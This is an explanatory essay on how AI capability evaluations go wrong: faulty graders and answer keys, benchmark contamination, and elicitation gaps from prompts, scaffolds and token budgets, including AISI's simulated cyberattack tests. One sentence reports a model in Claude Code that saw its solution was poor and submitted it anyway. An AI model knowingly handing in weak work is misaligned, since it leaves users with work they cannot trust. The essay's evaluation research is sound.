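Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both sides' claims on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so no answer had to be long. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, so answer length cannot be the whole explanation.

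On solvable River Crossing puzzles, by contrast, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs. Those puzzles used a boat for four, which makes them easier than their size suggests. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over, one pair at a time, in 197 repetitive crossings. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few solutions exist. It had little difficulty with the smallest puzzles, including the three-pair size on which most of Apple's models failed. But Gemini was a different model, so its success does not show that the Apple team tested the others unfairly.

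#### Why a small error rate can look like a collapse

A sudden fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model has stopped reasoning. If it makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting all L moves right is p^L. With the same 99% accuracy per move throughout, it would solve 53% of six-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and fewer than 1% of nine-disk puzzles.

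Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) overlook this in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested later models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy still collapsed, though usually at higher difficulty for the strongest models. On logic puzzles, most models began to fail at the third level of difficulty, but GPT-5 Pro kept succeeding up to the sixth. The team treats an abrupt fall as a sign of pattern matching rather than genuine reasoning, but the formula they give, p^L, predicts an abrupt fall even for a model whose skill is constant. They also counted badly formatted answers as failures and did not raise the token budget for harder puzzles, so some of the failures may have had other causes.

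If small errors are the problem, correcting them should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into its 1,048,575 moves and asked for each one separately. For every move they collected answers until one had k more votes than any other. If a model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer wins the vote with probability

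1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p at 99% and k at 4, the vote is wrong about once in 96 million moves, which gives a 99% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error. Meyerson and colleagues achieved an error-free run using fairly small models without special training in reasoning.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the solution method for Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, in which two rows of pieces must change places. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time and tended to repeat the same mistake, so more votes could not correct it. The hard moves differed from model to model, which suggests that the difficulty did not come from the puzzle alone.

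Pushkin and Abbé recovered many of these moves by having the model predict eight moves ahead, which could show where a mistake would lead. OpenAI's o4-mini then solved 76% of puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, which take 195 moves. Voting on single moves had failed beyond 11 pieces. The later GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 pieces, which take 323 moves.

The impossible River Crossing puzzles therefore provided no evidence about the models' abilities. Under fairer conditions, the models still failed, but in a narrower way than the Apple team concluded. Models from 2025 could often state the method for the Tower of Hanoi and make individual moves correctly, but they could not reliably carry out a long series of moves without help. In the experiments that overcame this, outside software tracked the position and compared the answers, so the model and software succeeded together. None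 of the experiments included the models released later in 2026.

### When is an excuse legitimate?

If evaluators can blame any failure on the test conditions, no result could show that a model lacks an ability. Someone convinced that the model has the ability could blame the first failure on an unclear prompt, the next on the budget, and the one after that on some unknown mechanism.

To prevent this, an excuse should count only if the interfering factor is independent of the ability and removing it restores performance. Millière and Rathkopf apply similar conditions to the grammar test. Answering questions about sentences is a different skill from distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and scores generally rise when the model no longer has to answer questions. The lack of examples in the nested-sentence test also meets these conditions.

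An excuse that fails these conditions strengthens the evidence of a deficit. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the need for long answers and Gemini still failed, so answer length alone cannot explain the failure. Some other obstacle might remain, but each one an evaluator removes without effect leaves fewer alternatives to a real deficit. If nobody has tested an excuse, the question remains open, and an evaluator should report it as open.

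Any help given to a model during a test must not supply the missing ability. A calculator will raise a model's arithmetic score whether or not the model can do arithmetic. Evaluators can check for this by giving the same help to a system known to lack the ability. If its score rises just as much, the gain comes from the help. Evaluators should also use new problems, since a hint that works only on the original questions may have given away the answers.

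Whether a factor is independent depends on how the evaluator defines the ability. Shojaee and colleagues rejected the use of computer programs in their puzzles, comparing it to a student using software in an exam on integration by hand. That is a good objection when testing whether a model can carry out a long procedure unaided, but not when testing whether it can get the puzzle solved by any method. The two sides in the Apple dispute were partly arguing about different abilities, which they could have avoided by agreeing beforehand on what a correct program would show.

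## How often do graders mark correct answers as wrong?

A model can use an ability and still fail because the grader is at fault. No answer to the impossible River Crossing puzzles could have passed. More often, a grader accepts one correct answer but rejects others, or uses an answer key that contains a mistake.

CORE-Bench, a benchmark from researchers at Princeton University, gives an AI agent the code and data from a published scientific paper. The agent must install the required software, run the code and answer questions about the results. In late November 2025, the researchers reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%. A week later, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, they reported that the same model scored 78% with a different scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Code, and 95% after they corrected the grading. Nicholas Carlini, who had tried Claude Code, had alerted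 them to the problems with the original scaffold and the grading.

Re-marking eight tasks as correct and removing one raised the score by 17 points. Switching the scaffold to Claude Code raised it more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did better with Claude Code, but the older Opus 4.1 did worse.

Some of the grading faults came from a sensible precaution. The researchers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range where a further run should fall. For three runs, the usual formula is

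mean ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3),

where s is the standard deviation of the results. If all three runs gave exactly the same number, s was zero and the range shrank to a single point. An agent could then fail because its computer had rounded a distant decimal place differently. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, or the agent solved them by a correct method that the researchers had not expected. The task they removed needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked.

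Opus 4.5's scores on the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, correspond to 10 failures in 45 tasks before manual correction and 2 in 44 afterwards. Most of its apparent weaknesses were therefore faults in the test. The leaderboard gives a manually corrected score only for Opus 4.5, so the model's lead over the others partly reflects more careful marking.

### Why the faults appear late

The best agent scored about 20% on CORE-Bench when the benchmark was new. Weak agents reveal few grading faults because an agent that cannot install the required software never produces an answer for the grader to reject. Their many real failures also make the few that the grader causes hard to notice.

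Suppose that a share e of the items in a benchmark rejects every correct answer, and that a model solves a share p of the sound items. The model fails all the bad items and a share 1 − p of the sound ones. The share of its failures that fall on bad items is therefore

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − p)).

The model might have failed some of the bad items anyway. If it could have solved them at the same rate as the sound ones, multiplying the result by p gives the share of failures for which the grader alone is to blame. With 5% bad items, the figures are:

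| Sound items solved | Measured score | Failures on bad items | Failures due to the grader alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 10% | 5% |
| 80% | 76% | 21% | 17% |
| 95% | 90% | 51% | 49% |
| 99% | 94% | 84% | 83% |

Nine of CORE-Bench's 45 tasks were faulty, so e was 20%. If those tasks had rejected every correct answer, an agent that scored 20% would have solved a quarter of the sound tasks, and the grader alone would have caused about one in 16 of its failures. Someone checking a few failures at random could easily have missed the problem.

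The bad items lower the score by e × p, which can never exceed 5 percentage points in this example, so the score does not become much less accurate as the model improves. But they greatly distort the apparent error rate. A model that fails 1% of sound items appears to fail 6% of all items, and anyone who studies those failures to learn what the model cannot do will mostly be looking at bad items.

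### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software. A model receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood before programmers fixed it. Hidden tests then check whether the model's changes solve the problem without breaking anything else. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems, with three experts per problem, and selected 500 for a cleaner version called SWE-bench Verified.

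Many faults survived this review. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found that 59.4% of these problems had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best model or programmer.

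That percentage applies only to problems that o3 found hard, and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark. If nobody could solve those 82 fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9% after gaining only six points in six months, so progress may have slowed because there was little left to gain.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one case, the task was to make Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, include information in its diagrams from type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a program expects. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmer had written but the problem description did not mention. A model could add the requested feature, choose another name for the function, and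 fail before the tests checked whether the feature worked.

Another 18.8% had tests for things the description did not request. One programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once, but the benchmark described only one of them. Models often fixed that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI also found that models had seen the problems or their solutions in training. This contamination raises scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

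This does not show how many points the models gained from contamination. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, which added about six points to its score. In one task, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that the Django web framework had added such a setting around version 4.1. A programmer who solved only the stated problem would have failed this task, but a model that had memorized the original fix could pass. Some of the other 30 successes may have been lucky guesses.

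OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too. An automated filter examined the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a second review, five software engineers formed their own opinions of each flagged task before seeing the automated analysis, and they found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

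Besides strict tests and missing instructions, the reviewers found misleading descriptions and tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The broken tasks cannot all have been impossible, because a model that failed every one of them could have scored at most about 70%, and the best model scored 80.3%. It must have passed at least 28% of the tasks judged broken in the first review, or at least 42% of those that the engineers considered broken. It may have benefited from lax tests, guessed the unstated requirements or remembered the original code.

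### Mistakes in the answer key

Academic questions with short answers should be easier to mark than software, provided that the answer key is right. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 very difficult questions on subjects from mathematics to classics. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tried each question on several leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed.

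This filter tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of them correctly appears to fail. Suppose that 5% of the submitted questions had wrong keys and that the models could solve 80% of the others. The filter would remove that 80% but almost none of the questions with wrong keys, so by the formula above, about 21% of the remaining questions would have wrong keys.

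Human reviewers would then have to find the mistakes, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The article reports that the research organisation FutureHouse audited the biology and chemistry answers, using human reviewers and AI to compare them with published research, and found that about 29% were wrong or misleading.

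Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole benchmark. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions changed only the explanation of an answer, which does not affect the score, so these numbers do not mean that most of the answers were wrong. Where the team changed the question or the answer itself, models' scores rose 30–40 percentage points. GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52% on those questions, and from 33% to 43% on the benchmark overall. Comparing the two gains suggests that about a quarter of the questions without images had errors in the question or answer.

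After the corrections, GPT-5.2 did better on the repaired questions than on the benchmark as a whole. Some of these questions may have been fairly easy and had passed the filter only because the key was wrong. But Zhai and colleagues, who work for the AI developer Alibaba, used models to check answers and suggest repairs. Although human experts made the final decisions, the models' suggestions could have biased the new key towards answers that models tend to give.

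Some of the corrections are also debatable. One question concerned a technique in which one model drafts text and another determines how much of it to accept. The question was what share of the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than all of it, because the hardware performs the two jobs with different rounding. The team changed the answer to exactly all of it, which is correct in theory, but an engineer could defend the original answer as what happens in practice.

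Errors in the answer key also made the models seem more overconfident than they were. On HLE, models have to state how confident they are in each answer. On the revised questions, the measured mismatch between GPT-5.2's confidence and its accuracy fell from 63 to 28 on a 100-point scale. The model had often been confident in correct answers that were marked wrong under the old key.

A smaller version of the exam, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. The testing company Artificial Analysis includes it in its overall index of model ability, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A language model decides whether each answer matches the key, so marking errors could occur even if the key were perfect.

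#### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems for testing AI, shows how badly evaluators can underestimate the number of errors in a test. Its maker, the research organisation Epoch AI, had mathematicians check a random sample of problems a second time, and they found errors in about one in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in the full review in June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original set.

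After allowing for errors in an estimated 10% of the problems, Epoch AI had concluded that about 20% were probably beyond the models of the time. The errors it later found could account for all of that 20%, though some may not have caused a correct answer to be marked wrong.

Correcting FrontierMath raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Correcting HLE also did not reverse the order of any two models. Faulty items therefore seem to matter less for choosing between models than for measuring how much of a subject a model has mastered.

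Formal proofs can be graded without an answer key. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a newer set of 68 problems for which models write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check whether a proof is valid. But someone must first translate each problem into Lean, and a mistake in the translation could make a problem impossible or much too easy.

### Which errors an audit can find

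An audit of failed items can find correct answers that graders marked wrong, but finding wrong answers that they marked correct requires an audit of passed items. OpenAI chose its 138 problems because o3 often failed them, and the CORE-Bench researchers concentrated their manual marking on tasks that agents had not solved, so neither review could show whether graders are generally too harsh.

To correct a score S, an auditor needs to know both a, the share of failures that were really correct, and b, the share of successes that were really wrong. The corrected score is

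S × (1 − b) + (1 − S) × a.

If a model scores 80% and 40% of the answers marked wrong were correct, regrading them raises the score to 88%. But if 10% of the answers marked correct were wrong, regrading those too brings the score back to 80%, so an auditor who checked only the failures would overstate it by eight points. At a score of 95%, regrading the failures can add at most five points, and errors in just over 5% of the answers marked correct would cancel that gain.

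Graders also sometimes mark wrong answers as correct. The CORE-Bench researchers mention that TauBench, another test of AI agents, counted empty responses as successful. Software maintainers also reject some code that passes its tests.

The SWE-Bench Pro audit is better evidence on the balance between the two errors because OpenAI looked for both. Lax testing was the engineers' most common choice of main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. In both reviews, faults that could make a correct solution fail were much more common, affecting roughly a quarter of the tasks. But the filter that selected tasks for review used records of models' failures, which may have made overly strict tests easier to find than lax ones. Faulty tasks also don't always produce wrong marks. A lax test does no harm if the model's fix is complete, and an overly strict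 one does none if the model happens to choose the expected function name.

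## How much more can a model do when it is tested with more effort?

A grader can mark only what a model produces, and models often produce better work when evaluators try harder to elicit it. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a given test and its score with the best known elicitation method. Any estimate of this gap is provisional because someone may find a better method. Evaluators can work on the prompt, the scaffold or the token budget, and the gain from each has changed a great deal since 2022.

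### Step-by-step prompting

The best-known example is *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022), which added "Let's think step by step" before each answer from InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI's customers were already using. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, which has harder school problems. The prompt led the model to write out intermediate steps, without any retraining.

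The exact wording mattered too. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) reports that "Let's think" by itself gave 57.5% on MultiArith. An automated search for better prompts found a longer one, ending "to be sure we have the right answer", that reached 82.0%. An evaluator who had asked InstructGPT the questions without a prompt like these would have concluded that it could hardly do arithmetic problems, and the results would not have revealed the mistake.

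*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed many techniques for getting more out of a trained model, including tools, prompts, scaffolds and ways of choosing among several answers. Different techniques help with different tasks, so the review converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing a developer would have to use in training to get the same improvement. If a model with a new scaffold matches one trained with five times as much computing, the scaffold's gain is 5. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some above 20. Where they needed extra training, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The review relied on published results rather than new experiments, and these probably overstate the gains, because inventors tend to report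 the tasks on which their methods work.

Developers have since trained models to do much of this without being asked. A reasoning model writes out its working whether or not the prompt mentions steps. According to *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), asking such models to think step by step now brings only marginal gains. Worked examples from the dataset, which many evaluators still put in their prompts, significantly lower the scores. The study suggests that models get distracted from the problem by imitating the examples' style and format. Evaluators who use worked examples can therefore create an elicitation gap, even though the method used to help reduce it.

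### Larger token budgets

The largest gaps reported in 2026 came from letting models work for longer. Larger token budgets used to help little, because agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from a mistake long before they reached the limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the testing company Irregular, reports that models released since November 2025 could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

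AISI allowed 50 million tokens for each attempt at a task in which the agent had to find and exploit a security weakness. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens),

where a and b depend on the model and the tasks. Each doubling of the budget adds about b percentage points. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore helps about as much as going from 1 to 2 million, but takes 25 times as many extra tokens. About 8% of the tasks defeated every agent until the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The version of the task suite that AISI staff used in a later paper had 71 tasks, so 8% would be about six of them.

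*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to other subjects. It tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. All the models used the same simple scaffold. When the record of a model's work passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older parts with a summary so that it could keep going. It could also submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it learned only that the answer had been saved.

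The researchers did not need a separate test for each budget. They gave every agent the largest budget and noted how many tokens it had used when it first submitted a correct answer. If κᵢ is that number for run i, and there are N runs, the score at a budget of t tokens is

S(t) = (number of runs with κᵢ ≤ t) / N.

The budgets are smaller than they sound because they include everything the model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent rereads its record at every step. An agent with a 130,000-token record would use up 2.5 million tokens in about 20 steps and 50 million in about 400.

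The table gives the average gain from raising the budget above the upper end of what published evaluations typically allow.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
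| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. The small gains on the software benchmarks can be reconciled with AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account of the same research, which reports that performance on software tasks rose by about 25% between 1 and 10 million tokens. Most of that rise comes below the 7.3 and 16 million tokens that the more generous evaluators already allow, so they would miss almost nothing. Stricter evaluators, who stop TerminalBench runs at under a million tokens, would miss a great deal.

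The gain on Humanity's Last Exam also depends on unusual help. It was 15.5 points when the software told models whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 when it did not. Few users could give a model this feedback on an exam question, because they would need to know the answer. Even the lower figure is generous, since a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. The feedback is much more realistic in the security tasks, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

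### Why the longest tasks fail first

AISI compared the time that tasks take people with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to complete them. The comparison covered 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own security tasks. The relationship was approximately

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^k,

with k between about 0.7 and 1. An eight-hour task would then need four to eight times as many tokens as a one-hour task. AISI's rule of thumb is steeper, with millions of tokens for an hour's work and billions for a week's, so neither version should be taken as exact.

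An agent with a fixed token limit can finish the short tasks but runs out of tokens partway through the long ones. The evaluator then records a failure, just as if the agent had no idea what to do.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, use differences between tasks to explain why the average success rate rises so smoothly with the token budget. Successful runs on any one task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so the chance of success is low below that range and climbs quickly within it. The average rises in a straight line if the ranges for different tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, because each doubling of the budget then brings a similar number of new tasks within reach.

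The clearest example is The Last Ones, a simulated company network that AISI built to test whether models can carry out a long cyberattack. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports tests with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, in which a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task in its standard security tests, and neither model would have finished the attack with that budget.

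More tokens do not help a model that lacks the necessary skill. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress on The Last Ones well before it used up its token budget. The Last Ones was also a small, poorly defended network. AISI has since built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two models, tested with their safeguards switched off, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

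The time a human expert needs for a task is also only a rough guide to how many tokens a model needs. Six tasks in AISI's standard security tests would take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time with the same limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

### From 2 hours to 14

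AISI summarises its standard security tests as a time horizon, but requires an 80% chance of success instead of METR's usual 50%. Giving the leading models 20 times as many tokens, 50 million instead of 2.5 million, raised the estimate about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to about 14.

The size of this increase is uncertain. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so a horizon of 14 hours is an extrapolation, and only the six longest tasks provide much evidence about horizons near that length. AISI has noted that without the small budget, success rates are too high to calculate horizons. The human times are also uncertain, since AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

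The 2-hour figure may also be too low. AISI obtained it from longer runs by counting only successes within the first 2.5 million tokens. An agent with a larger budget may spend those tokens exploring, but might have tried the most promising approach immediately if it had been told it had only 2.5 million. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised this problem with METR's cost data in a discussion of *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* in February 2026. METR (2026) accepts that a long run can stand in for shorter ones only if the agent would behave the same way under each budget, but says it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

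The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because the larger budget multiplied newer models' horizons by more than older models'. In an invented example, the larger budget might raise an older model's horizon from 20 to 48 minutes and a newer model's from 2 to 14 hours. The newer model is then 2.6 doublings ahead at the small budget and 4.1 doublings ahead at the large one, which is 60% more progress over the same period.

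A limited budget lowers a strong model's score more than a weak model's, because the strong model could have finished some of the longest tasks with more budget, while the weak one would fail them anyway. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks, and solving them more reliably, rather than by using fewer tokens. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

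The resulting doubling times were 40–50 days at the larger budget and 67–91 days at the smaller one, according to The Decoder's report on the AISI study. AISI had previously estimated 4.7 months, but that figure covered models since late 2024, so only part of the difference is due to the budget. At the pace measured with the smaller budget of 2.5 million tokens, a sevenfold increase in the horizon would take six to eight months. An evaluator who kept to that budget would see roughly the level of ability that one using the larger budget had seen half a year earlier.

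### Where extra effort made little difference

All six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on HealthBench, which scores answers in medical conversations against criteria written by doctors, stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that a larger budget helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. A model has no comparable way to check its medical advice. The models may also have lacked the necessary knowledge, or the grader may have missed improvements.

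Separate attempts did help on HealthBench. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten runs instead of using it all on one, the chance that at least one answer beat the median score rose from 50% to 78%. The models could give better answers than they usually did, but a patient who received all ten would not know which to trust.

Better scaffolds do not always help either. Critics suspected that METR was underestimating models by using its own general-purpose scaffolds instead of commercial coding products. In February 2026, METR compared the two. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, which has the model propose several actions, rate them and carry out the best.

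METR then recalculated the time horizons from many random resamples of the results, to see how easily chance could have changed the order. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so the two were about equal. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, though this difference was not statistically significant either. To check whether Claude Code needed more tokens, METR raised its budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, but the time horizon hardly changed.

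The records of the runs suggest some reasons. Both products normally work with a human user, and GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code carried out a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR had also paired each model with the METR scaffold that seemed to suit that model better, which left less room for improvement.

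Claude Code did raise Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench considerably, so the benefit of using it depends on the tasks and on which scaffold it replaces. METR's comparison was also limited because METR adapted the two products only roughly and did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might have worked better in Codex.

### The best of 21 models

*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger estimate of what benchmarks miss. Most of the team work at Martian, which develops software for choosing between models. They tested 21 models on 16 benchmarks, collecting ten answers from each model to every question, and compared the combined results with those of the best single model on each benchmark. According to the paper's title, benchmarks miss 82% of model performance, but this figure is a reduction in errors, and it describes the whole group of models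 rather than any one of them.

Fowler and colleagues calculated how much errors would fall in three cases. If each question went to the model most likely to answer it correctly, errors would fall by an average of 54%. If every model answered once and a judge always picked a correct answer when there was one, they would fall by 66%. If every model answered ten times instead, giving 210 answers per question, they would fall by 82%.

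Choosing the right model for each question is therefore enough to produce about two-thirds of the 82%. Collecting one answer from every model and choosing among the answers afterwards produces four-fifths of it. The last 16 points come from repeated attempts by all 21 models. None of the three figures measures how much a single model would gain from more attempts, so selection among models could account for nearly all of the 82%, and none of it can be read as one model's elicitation gap.

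A large group with a perfect judge will look impressive even if its members are weak. If model l answers a question correctly with probability pₗ, and each model makes k independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is

1 − ∏ₗ (1 − pₗ)^k.

If 21 models each have an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one solves it is 89% with one attempt each and almost 100% with ten. On multiple-choice questions, the group's success comes almost entirely from the judge picking out the right answer. The best model scored 94% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, and the group scored 100% with one answer per model. But 21 random guesses would include the right option 99.8% of the time.

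The averages also exaggerate the improvement, because each benchmark counts equally even if there were few errors left to fix. On one set of Python programming problems, accuracy rose from 97.4% to 100%, which counts as a 100% reduction in errors. Comparing average accuracy across the 16 benchmarks gives smaller figures.

| Method of selection | Average accuracy | Average of the 16 error reductions | Reduction in average error |
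|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% | – | – |
| Best model for each question, known in advance | 88.8% | 54% | 36% |
| One answer per model, perfect judge | 91.7% | 66% | 53% |
| Ten answers per model, perfect judge | 95.2% | 82% | 73% |

Fowler and colleagues assume that the judge costs nothing and never makes a mistake. They corrected the 54% figure for chance, because a model that seems best on a question after ten attempts may just have been lucky. The 210 answers alone cost an average of $9.34 per question, compared with 17 cents for the best single model, but the team expects that a more efficient method could achieve the same results for less.

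Some tasks have a judge of this kind. A programmer with good tests can discard every program that fails them, whichever model wrote it, and an attacker could likewise try several models. Someone with a medical question has no such test, so the judge would need to be able to answer the question, and the benchmark would partly measure the judge's ability.

### Is the gap shrinking?

Better training has reduced what evaluators can gain from clever prompts. On all five of McFadyen and colleagues' main benchmarks, newer models also tended to benefit less than older ones from dividing the budget among ten runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

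The gap caused by small token budgets has grown, at least in security tests. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, helps explain why. For models from every period it covers, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, but that number increased over time. The gain per token showed no consistent trend. An evaluator who keeps the same budget for years will therefore probably underestimate models by a growing margin, but one who raises the budget along with that number need not.

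Training is itself a form of elicitation, because developers reward a model for solving problems with checkable answers. By the end of training, the model should therefore use its abilities fairly well on similar problems. This gives less assurance about work that is hard to score, such as running a business. The model may also use its abilities less well when given much more computing than it used in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes models that improve only up to the most computing they used per task in training from those that keep improving beyond it. Tillman considers the second kind fairly recent and expects developers to get better at producing it. If so, even a model's developer may not know what it can do with a very large computing budget until someone pays to test it.

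### What is a fair budget?

A budget based on what a user would pay is fair for choosing a model for everyday work, but it can mislead someone assessing the risk of a cyberattack, who has to consider what a determined attacker could afford. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, which is cheap for tasks that can take an expert a whole day. But tests become expensive because evaluators need many tasks and several runs of each.

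Irregular suggests finding the most economical token budget by minimizing the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, almost every run fails, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to agents that have already made a fatal mistake.

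Testing a model at the most economical budget can still miss an ability. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If every run used its full budget, the larger budget would cost about four times as much per success (25 times the cost for six times as many successes), so a buyer might do better to repeat the short runs. But if the additional successes are on tasks that no short run has ever completed, such as The Last Ones, repetition will not help, and evaluators will need the large budget to see that the model can do them.

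When evaluators compare models with people, both should have the same amount to spend. METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) proposes a measure based on this idea. If s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars and s_H(x) is the human score for the same money, the expenditure horizon is the largest x at which

s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x).

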